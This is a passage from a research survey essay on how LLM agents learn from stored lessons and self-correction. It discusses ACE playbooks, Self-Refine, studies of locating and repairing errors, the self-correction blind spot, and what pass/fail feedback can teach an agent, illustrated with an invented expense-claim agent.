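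People also told the model a good deal about what counts as success. The judge's instructions describe three types of web task and what to check in each. For example, an agent asked for a shop's most popular searches must first sort the list by number of searches. An agent in a finance department would need its own instructions for the judge, written by someone who knew what the department accepts.

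ReasoningBank adds every new item to its memory and removes none, so a mistaken lesson stays there. Du lists trustworthy reflection as an open problem in agent memory. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting it.

### A playbook that grows by small edits

ExpeL and ReasoningBank both prompt the model to write general lessons. ExpeL instructs it not to mention particular attempts, and ReasoningBank instructs it to give advice that isn't tied to one website. This helps lessons transfer, but it discourages the model from recording facts it could not have known beforehand, such as the Leeds office's cost-centre code.

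In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping detail in the lessons an agent stores. They say earlier methods tend to reduce everything to brief, generic instructions, a problem they call "brevity bias". Their system, ACE, builds a "playbook", a long collection of short entries that might include strategies, facts about the domain and common mistakes.

The paper also describes a more sudden loss of information. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. In one run on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

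To avoid this, ACE never has a model rewrite the whole playbook. It divides the work among three roles:

- The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries helped or misled it.
- The Reflector studies the attempt and works out what there is to learn from it, over several rounds if necessary.
- The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or revised entries.

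Ordinary software then merges the changes into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has been helpful or harmful. In the expense agent's playbook, "Attach the itemised invoice to hotel claims" might have been helpful nine times and harmful once, perhaps because one hotel issued its invoices late.

On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE improved the average score by 17.0 points when it made small edits to the playbook and by only 3.6 when it rewrote the playbook each time. Zhang and colleagues found that giving reflection its own role made less difference, adding 1.7 points over AppWorld as a whole in a version of ACE that went through the training tasks once. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise the routine that ACE keeps fixed. It reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks, with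 4.8 times fewer attempts.

### What each system takes from the model and from the environment

| System | Who judges success | What it stores | How a new task gets it | What comes from the environment | What comes from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | The environment | A list of insights and past successes | The whole list, plus the successes at the most similar tasks | Observations, and whether each attempt succeeded | The comparison of attempts, the insights and the votes |
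| Voyager | GPT-4, from the state of the game | Programs | The five that best match a rough plan and recent feedback | Inventory, missing materials and code errors | Goals, code, verdicts and most knowledge of the game |
| ReasoningBank | The model that did the task | Up to three strategies per attempt | The strategies from the most similar past task | Web pages, or code and the output of commands | Verdicts, explanations and strategies |
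| ACE | Correct answers or the results of running code, where available; otherwise the model | Short entries with helpful and harmful counts | The playbook goes into the prompt | Results of running code, and any answers people supply | Lessons, edits and the marking of entries |

In all four systems, the model works out why an attempt went as it did, but the amount of evidence it has varies. ExpeL's model is told which attempts failed and can often compare them with a success, whereas ReasoningBank's may have only its own judgment that something went wrong. The environment column also leaves out a good deal of human work. For example, people wrote the functions Voyager uses to act in Minecraft and made them report missing materials.

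### ACE with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with and without showing the Reflector the correct answers, which helps separate the model's own knowledge from the information in the feedback. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, in all three roles.

Besides AppWorld, ACE was tested on two financial tasks. In FiNER, a model labels items in company filings with one of 139 categories from a reporting standard. In Formula, it applies financial concepts and calculates an answer. ACE learned either from separate training tasks or during the test, where it answered each question before learning from it. The figures are percentages, and those for AppWorld are averages of four measures of completion.

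| How ACE learned | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| From training tasks, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| From training tasks, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| During the test, with correct answers | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| During the test, without them | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, the correct answers hardly mattered. An agent that runs code finds out at once if a command fails, and this told the Reflector most of what it needed. (The 59.5 also includes a round of practice on the training tasks; without it, the score was 56.1.)

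On FiNER, by contrast, ACE gained 7.6 points from the training tasks with correct answers but 0.4 without them. When it learned during the test without answers, it scored 3.4 points lower than the model with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when there is no reliable feedback. A wrong category probably looks as plausible as the right one to a model that doesn't know the standard well, so rereading the attempt won't reveal the error.

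On Formula, most of the gain remained without the answers, perhaps because a model can recheck a calculation. Learning during the test worked slightly better on this task without the answers, which suggests that differences of a couple of points mean little.

The drop on FiNER did not recur with the other three models in the paper's appendix. When these models learned during the test without correct answers, GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 points, GPT-OSS-120B gained 3.9 and Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.1. They had neither answers nor code to run, so the useful content of their playbooks must have come from the filings and their own knowledge. This suggests that reflection can sometimes help a model apply what it already knows. All three gained more from the training tasks when they had the answers, though for Llama the difference was under a point.

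In discussing limitations, Zhang and colleagues write that ACE relies on "a reasonably strong Reflector", and that the playbook can become noisy or even harmful if the Reflector fails to draw meaningful lessons. They add that the playbook will lack useful insights in domains where no model can extract them. This comes close to stating the prior-knowledge assumption, though they don't give an example of such a domain.

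Their appendix seems to contradict the first of these warnings. They kept DeepSeek-V3.1 as Generator and Curator on FiNER and changed only the Reflector. GPT-OSS-120B does worse than DeepSeek on this task when working alone, but using it as the Reflector still raised the score from 70.7% to 76.6%. The score was 78.3% with DeepSeek as the Reflector and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. It was still 76.1% when a Reflector instructed to give harmful advice took over at every fifth step. It fell below 70.7% only when the advice was harmful at every step.

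But the 78.3% comes from the run that supplied the correct answers, so the Reflectors in these tests apparently had them too. A model that sees the right category only has to describe when to use it, which takes much less knowledge than working out that its first choice was wrong. Repeating the comparison without the answers would show whether a stronger Reflector can make up for missing feedback.

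## Can a model find and fix its own errors without outside help?

An agent with no answer key has more to do than ACE's Reflectors did. It must notice that an attempt failed, find the step that went wrong and fix it. Doing all this without external feedback is called intrinsic self-correction, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models can do it. Most of their experiments use maths, logic or programming problems, whose answers are easy to check.

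### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is based on the way people revise their own writing. Someone might write "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, notice that it sounds rude and soften it. A single model writes a draft, then comments on it and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with no outside check on the work. The prompts include examples of comments that identify a specific fault and suggest a change.

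The benefit depended heavily on the task. In preference comparisons, GPT-4's revised dialogue replies scored 74.6%, against 25.4% for its first drafts. On school maths problems, revision raised its accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in maths to a failure to notice errors. ChatGPT reported that everything looked good in its own solutions to 94% of the maths problems. It had solved only 75% of the problems correctly, so it approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. The gain was more than five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

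One of the larger gains from Self-Refine probably came from an instruction that the model received only at the revision stage. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and ChatGPT's coverage of them rose from 44% to 67% with Self-Refine. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the prompt for the first draft didn't make clear that the text had to use all the concepts. When they added that instruction, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revising it with Self-Refine's prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

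### Noticing that an answer is wrong

Huang and colleagues also tested how much self-correction depends on knowing which answers are wrong. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, up to two times. In one version, software compared each answer with the correct answer and stopped the model as soon as it was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

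The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, this time without access to Wikipedia. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | After revision, stopping at the known answer | After two revisions, without known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
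| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when self-correction used the known answers and fell when it did not. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

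The largest drop, GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, may be largely due to the prompt. Huang and colleagues told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, and the wrong options in that test often look plausible. They therefore tried three other prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, including one stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. After two revisions, its scores were between half a point and three points lower, which is better described as a lack of improvement than as serious harm. Llama 2, a weaker model, still lost many correct answers whatever the wording.

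### The objection to known answers as feedback

Using known answers to decide when to stop makes self-correction look better in two ways. First, the process stops once an answer is correct, so the model can't spoil it and the score can't fall. Second, the model learns when an answer is wrong and can rule it out. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A program that started with GPT-3.5's answers and replaced the wrong ones by guessing at random among the remaining options, twice if needed, would fix half of the errors and score about 88%. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% using its own written feedback, so the feedback may have contributed very little.

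Huang and colleagues direct this objection at Reflexion, among other methods. It applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, which relied on known answers, because in real use someone who already had the answer would not need to ask. But it doesn't apply to Reflexion's hand-written rule for the simulated homes or to the tests its programming agent wrote. It also doesn't apply to an expense agent whose claims system rejects a form, since that feedback would exist in ordinary use.

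Known answers are also less of a problem when the agent learns from some questions and is tested on others, as in ACE's training-task experiments, because the score then measures what carried over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Reflection*, call their method "feedback-free" on this basis. Their model answers new questions in one pass, guided by stored reflections, so the test is fair. But it acquired those reflections in training from known answers and the results of running code, so it still relied on people or software to establish what was correct.

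Another objection is that answering, reviewing and answering again takes several times as much computation as answering once. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Locating the faulty step

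A model that knows its attempt failed still has to find where it went wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this ability separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, to simple problems such as sorting words, matching brackets and tracking objects that people swap. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to sort four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

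Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the five tasks, and software marked most of those in the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise, yet they agreed almost perfectly with each other. The five models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of them, found the exact step where the first mistake occurred, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 managed at most 14.8%. Checking every step separately helped some models find more mistakes, but also led them to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

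Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where each mistake was, but not what was wrong. The model replaced the faulty step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0% to 11% of the right answers wrong. Going back to a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers. They conclude that models are held back mainly by their difficulty in finding mistakes. Finding mistakes does seem to be the bigger obstacle, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model knew the location.

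Whether correction helps also depends on how often the first answer is right, because a more accurate agent has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. For the task of tracking swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same process would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

An agent usually has only its own guess about where the mistake is. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested whether such guesses help, using maths problems that three older models had got wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors when it simply rechecked its work, but only 15.5% when the prompt also contained its own guess about the faulty step. Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek's rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, but it had made only 30 errors. A wrong diagnosis can therefore be worse than none, so the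 expense agent might do better to start a claim again than to read a note that blames the wrong field.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with. A model that has the correct answer may therefore still struggle to identify which step went wrong, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

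### Repairing a known failure

In programming, tests can detect failures, so researchers can study how well a model repairs errors separately from how well it notices them. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had models write Python programs and ran them against the tests supplied with each problem. When a program failed, the model saw an error message or an input that had produced the wrong output. It then explained the failure and wrote a new version. This is not strictly intrinsic self-correction, because the tests provide external feedback.

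Olausson and colleagues compared self-repair with using the same number of attempts to write new programs from scratch. On APPS, a collection of hard programming problems, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote only two programs and tried ten repairs on each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh ones. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and that repeated repairs do little for a badly conceived program.

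When the experiment had a stronger model explain the failures, weaker models repaired their programs more successfully. GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-3.5 either repairing alone or starting again, at every budget tested. Weak models can therefore sometimes act on a good diagnosis that they could not have produced. This helps explain why the weak model StarChat-beta gained nothing from reflecting, a question that Reflexion left open.

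People diagnosed errors in GPT-4's programs better than GPT-4 did. Sixteen participants commented on 40 of its failed programs, and GPT-4 tried to repair each one using either their comments or its own.

| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, with GPT-4's comments | Repairs that passed, with human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
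| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 wrote the repaired code whether the comments came from the human participants or from GPT-4 itself, so it could make many repairs that its own comments had not led to. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The participants also said they were unsure in seven comments, which GPT-4 never did.

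Besides diagnosing errors, the participants sometimes proposed a different approach to the whole problem, which is closer to teaching than to pointing out an error. Some of the gap may therefore come from programming methods that GPT-4 didn't know or had failed to apply.

### When is checking easier than producing?

One argument for self-correction is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku takes a long time, but checking that every row, column and box contains the right digits is quick. If most tasks were like this, a model could often recognise a bad answer even when it couldn't avoid writing one.

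In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. One such task is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Finding a combination may take many tries, but checking one takes a single calculation. Another is listing several separate answers, such as politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name individually.

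In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on newer models. One task, SAT, is to make each of a set of variables true or false so that a long logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, clause by clause. At the other extreme, they used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after revision without external feedback.

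| Model | SAT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Revision helped in every row, which differs from the 2023 results, but on the exam only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. The two tasks also differed greatly in how many correct answers the models lost. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On the exam, it started with 11% of the questions right, kept only 2.5%, and changed the rest to wrong answers. Its score still rose because it changed more wrong answers to right ones. This looks more like swapping one guess for another than recognising mistakes.

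Stav and colleagues also found, in a varied set of reasoning tasks, that revision tended to help more when the task was easier to check. Two other models rated how easy each kind of task was to check, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the average gain from revision (0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). The study did not compare revision with majority voting or other uses of the same computation, so the gains show that a second pass can help, but not that it is the best use of that computation.

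### What a checker needs to know

In the easy cases, SAT and the Game of 24, the task states all the conditions a correct answer must meet, and the model needs only basic logic or arithmetic to check them. Many practical tasks don't state what makes an answer correct, so the model must already know this or find it out before it can check its answer.

This can go wrong with the question about New York politicians. Checking names one at a time is easier than judging the whole list, but only if the model has learned where each politician was born. If its weights contain a false birthplace, it may well approve the name for the same reason it wrote it down. The expense agent has the same difficulty with its hotel claim. It can check that the amount and date on the form match those on the card slip, but it can't confirm that a card slip is acceptable without the finance department's rule, and rereading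 the claim won't supply that rule.

This may also explain why Self-Refine did so well on dialogue. Models have read a vast amount of polite and impolite writing, so they can often tell which of two replies people would prefer. Huang and colleagues similarly note that a model may be able to judge whether a response is inappropriate and still fail to find an error in its own reasoning. Models had probably read much less that would help them judge the financial labels in ACE's tests.

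Missing domain knowledge can't fully explain the earlier failures, though. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks in which people need no expertise to spot a mistake, and GPT-4 still failed to locate the mistake in nearly half the cases. A better prompt or better training might fix the problem when a model has the knowledge to check its work but fails to use it, while a model that lacks the knowledge needs information from outside.

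### Reasoning models and the self-correction blind spot

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. These reasoning models often stop partway through, write something like "Wait" and try another approach, so what looks like a first attempt often includes some self-correction.

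Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. The test presents a model with the same mistake in two forms. In one, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the software inserts "The answer is 3" as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has the knowledge and isn't using it. Tsui defines the size of this "blind spot" as

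B = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) ÷ (accuracy when the error is the user's).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors attributed to users and 20% of the same errors attributed to itself, B is 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, B averaged 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial sums to multi-step maths, and the blind spot also appeared in logic problems.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without this prompt, and some did slightly better with errors attributed to themselves. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples are mostly polished answers, whereas reasoning models' working contains many false starts and corrections. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such working reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of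 these examples were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it seems to have acquired a general habit of reconsidering.

These results lend some support to the strong form of the prior-knowledge assumption, in which reflection helps a model use what it already knows. But they concern mistakes that researchers inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or may again have failed to use it. The blind spot is real, but removing it might fix only a modest share of the mistakes that models actually make. Every answer in the main test contained a mistake, so the gains from "Wait" don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

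Other work broadly agrees that training matters. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) reports that models without reinforcement learning for self-correction usually did worse after reflecting, often because they changed correct answers to wrong ones. It adds a second training stage that gives the model its own first answer and rewards it for fixing errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested could recover from some inserted errors, but all except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

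*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial mistakes did not teach models to correct themselves, even when the examples covered a wide range of plausible errors. Tsui's fine-tuning may have worked better because its examples came from the natural output of reasoning models.

A model can also be trained on its own reflections. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt software problems and explain what had happened, then trained it on the explanations alone. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, with no notes in its prompt. The model could see available test feedback when it wrote the explanations, so the result is evidence that reflection can turn feedback into better behaviour, but it doesn't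 show what the model could have learned without feedback.

### Which of the older findings still hold?

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al.) makes a general claim that is now out of date. Reasoning models can recover from their own errors in maths and logic without being told that something is wrong, and even ordinary models from 2025 and 2026 do better when they review their answers to problems that are easy to check.

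The objection to using known answers still stands, because it concerns how researchers measure improvement and so applies to models of any strength. The finding that good feedback makes repair easier also stands, and the 2026 tests on optimisation programs described earlier support it.

It is less clear how well current models locate mistakes. GPT-4's 52.9% is too old to describe them, and inserted errors are a poor substitute for the ones models make naturally. The good results also may not extend to agents at work. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs problems whose answers software can check, so models practice self-correction most where correctness is easiest to define. A reasoning model could spend an hour reconsidering the expense claim and still have no way of knowing which documents the finance department accepts.

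## Can failed attempts teach an agent something it did not know?

An agent that submits its expense claim at least gets a response, and even a rejection without a reason rules something out. What the agent learns depends on how much information the response contains and which explanations the agent already had in mind.

### How much a pass or fail can convey

Information theory measures information in bits. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, describes one bit as enough to choose between two equally likely alternatives, such as left or right at a fork in the road. A result that the agent expects carries less. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, the average information in finding out whether it passed is

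H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The average information from a pass/fail result is highest, at one bit, when passing and failing are equally likely. When failure is 95% likely, the average falls to about 0.29 bits, because a failure provides 0.07 bits and a success, which provides 4.3 bits, is rare.

An agent that nearly always fails learns very little from each failure. The blog post *bits per sample* makes this point about training. A model learning to complete "The sky is" can see the right word, or it can guess and find out only whether the guess was right. If it guesses, it might learn that "halcyon" is wrong, then that "serendipity" is wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 entries.

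The expense agent would have the same trouble with the Leeds office's cost-centre code, 4471. If every four-digit code is equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 13.3 bits of information (log₂ 10,000). Guessing and resubmitting would take about 5,000 attempts on average, whereas reading the code on an old Leeds claim would give the agent all of that information at once.

Error messages and changed screens can also carry many bits of information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes the extreme case, where the feedback reveals the best action no matter what the agent just did. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), language models planned actions for physical systems run by software. With detailed feedback about errors, they completed 76.4% to 87.9% of tasks, depending on the model. A version that reported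 only that an error had occurred had the second-lowest success rate of the four tested.

Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards gives a language model only a few bits of information, yet it often improves the model quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author calls speculative, suggests that this is because those bits bear directly on the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. This works only when the model is already close to the behaviour it needs, and it could not teach a model language from scratch. The argument is about changing weights, but notes in a context window probably have a similar limit.

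### A rejected form with four explanations

An invented example shows how prior knowledge and feedback combine. The claims system rejects a form without giving a reason. The agent considers four explanations and gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. The last one, that the project code has closed, is true. In this example, exactly one explanation is right and the correct fix always works.

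The agent can fix the most likely problem, resubmit the form, and rule out that explanation if the form fails again. Alternatively, the system might display the message "Check project status", which has a 90% chance of appearing if the code has closed and a 1% chance otherwise.

| What the agent has seen | Wrong date format | Unreadable receipt | Over the hotel limit | Closed project code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
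| The first rejection | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Fixing the date fails | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Fixing the receipt fails too | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Reducing the amount fails too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Or:* the first rejection came with the message | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The first two failed fixes barely raise the agent's confidence in the true explanation. The third failure settles the question because the agent was 95% sure that the fix would work. An unexpected failure can therefore teach an agent a great deal, but this agent had to work through two wrong explanations before it got one.

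The message does most of this work in one step. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of seeing the message if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48.

The closed code is now the likeliest explanation, so the agent tests it next and the form goes through.

The 90% and 1% are also prior knowledge, so how much an agent learns from a message depends partly on what it already knows. An agent that didn't know what "project status" meant might think the message equally likely under all four explanations, and then its probabilities wouldn't change.

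Language models don't do this arithmetic when they write reflections, so the example shows what an ideal reasoner could learn. Some models make much poorer use of feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command right after seeing it fail. Agent software usually copies the failed command word for word into the context window, followed by the error message, on the assumption that the model will then avoid repeating the command. According to the paper, this assumption is well supported for capable models.

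### Explanations the agent never considers

Suppose the agent had never considered that the project code might be closed. That explanation would have a probability of zero, and no number of bare rejections could raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. After three failed fixes, the agent would have eliminated every explanation on its list. It could infer that an explanation was missing, but not which one. It would have to think of more explanations, which again depends on its weights, or look for clues.

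In a log from *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to work out which keys opened which boxes. It first guessed that the colours had to match, then tried a rule based partly on shapes, and both failed. It then picked up several boxes and saw that they had shapes on different numbers of faces: one on the red box, two on the pink, three on the purple. After another failed attempt at matching colours, it used these counts and found the correct rule. The failures were evidence against its first ideas, but the new idea came from examining the boxes.

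*EvoBelief* (2026) tested how much wrong expectations can hurt an agent's performance. In two groups of tasks, hidden rules meant that the solution required a step the model's training gave it no reason to expect, and the limit of 24 steps was too short to find it by chance. Agents that relied on the model's expectations almost never succeeded. They solved about half of a control group of tasks, which had no hidden rules but kept other obstacles such as a decoy key, so the hidden rules caused the failures in the first two groups. The paper's own agent, which learns rules, tests them by experiment and plans with those that hold up, did about equally well on all three groups.

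An agent can also rule out the right explanation too early. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a run in which Claude Opus 5 played a game about combining gems. After one failed combination, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and went back to a plan that scored 426. A single failure was weak evidence for such a broad rule, and following the rule kept the agent from testing it. This run is an illustration, and the paper doesn't estimate how often this happens.

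Stopping too soon seems to have been a common problem in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), where five models had to discover the rules of an imaginary "alien market". GPT-5 did much better than the others, but it also ran many more experiments. The others tended to make a few observations and then propose rules that fitted them. A possible reason, suggested by *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), is that exploring requires a model to depart from the behaviour it is most confident in.

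One remedy is to make the agent's guesses easier to check. The agent in *Schema* (2026) writes its theory of an unfamiliar environment as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to choose experiments. It solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a test with hidden rules, and needed fewer failed attempts to discover those rules.

An agent's prior knowledge determines which explanations it considers and tests, while how quickly it rules out the wrong ones depends on the feedback. In the strong form of the prior-knowledge assumption, the right answer is already among the explanations the agent could think of, and a bare failure may be enough to make the agent consider it, as when it thought of the itemised invoice. The weak form allows the answer to start with a tiny probability, or to be missing until the agent reads or observes something that suggests it. On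 this account, failed attempts can teach an agent a fact that was never in its weights, but a bare "rejected" will rarely do so unless there are few possibilities.

### When failure is partly luck

In the four-explanation example, the right fix always works. If the claims system also rejected a fifth of correct claims at random, the first failed fix would lower the probability of the date explanation to 0.17 instead of zero. The agent would need several attempts to be confident in any explanation, and a note based on a single attempt could easily be wrong.

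*Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation with FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a pit. In the standard version, a move has a one-third chance of going in the intended direction and a one-third chance of slipping to each side. A player can therefore fall into a pit after a sensible move or succeed after a reckless one.

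These odds are public, so a model might have learned them in training. The researchers therefore added a version in which the player slips to one side two-thirds of the time and never to the other. They ran Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model, on 50 maps for ten rounds and then tested it on 50 new maps.

The study compared two ways of taking notes, with ten plain retries as a baseline. In trajectory reflection, the agent reviewed each attempt as a whole, much as in Reflexion. With what the paper calls stateful knowledge, the agent predicted what was likely to happen from a particular situation in the game, or state, and revised the prediction using the outcomes of several earlier attempts. A trajectory note might be "avoid moving right early", while a stateful note might be "moving right is dangerous next to a pit". The stateful note should be more useful on a different map.

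Stateful knowledge did best on every measure in both versions of the game. Agents using trajectory reflection sometimes decided after one lucky move that a direction was safe from slipping, while the stateful agent worked out that the altered ice was lopsided. This fits the weak form, because the agent could not have known about the lopsided ice from training but probably did know that ice in this game is slippery, so the right kind of explanation was already available to it.

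All the agents did worse on the new maps. On the altered ice, performance fell by 33% with trajectory reflection and by 16% with stateful knowledge. The slipping rule was the same on the practice maps and the new ones, so these drops measure how well the notes carried over to a new layout, not how well the agents adapted to a new rule.

It is also unclear which score dropped. Song, Feng and colleagues measured both the share of games in which the agent reached the goal and the share of moves that were good, and they don't specify which one the percentages describe. They also define a good move in two ways, once as a move that doesn't lead to a fall and once as the choice with the lowest risk of death. Luck affects results under the first definition much more than under the second. Nor do they specify whether the drops are relative or in percentage points. A 33% drop from a score of 60% would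 leave about 40% if it is relative and 27% if it is in percentage points. The comparison favours stateful knowledge on any of these readings, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The reason for the stateful agent's advantage is also uncertain. To keep the number of attempts equal, it stored a note only for the starting position and wrote new predictions for other positions with that note in view. But it combined evidence from several attempts, while the trajectory agent reflected on one at a time. Combining attempts should help when luck plays a large part, whatever form the notes take. Letting the trajectory agent review the same set of attempts would show how much of the benefit came from tying notes to states.

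Another version of the agent kept a note for every position it visited. It updated the notes backwards from the end of each attempt, so a warning about one square could change its assessment of the previous one. This is a way to handle credit assignment, because the agent can trace a fall back to the point where falling became hard to avoid. The agent began to describe positions as "recoverable" or "irrecoverable", depending on whether a safe route to the goal remained. With practice, it used "irrecoverable" earlier in its attempts. The researchers support this with examples and word counts, which show that the warnings spread backwards but not how much they improved play.

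Song, Feng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on chess puzzles, letting it try out moves in a simulator before choosing one. The model learned faster when more of the simulated moves came from a strong chess program. When the moves were random, its reflections still looked orderly, but they described pieces and positions that weren't on the board.

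## Can a model write the procedures it needs from what it already knows?

The methods so far start from at least one attempt. Suppose the company instead asks its expense agent to write a skill for filing hotel claims before it has filed any. The agent has no rejection to explain and no old claims to copy, so it can draw only on the wording of the task, any files that come with it, and its weights.

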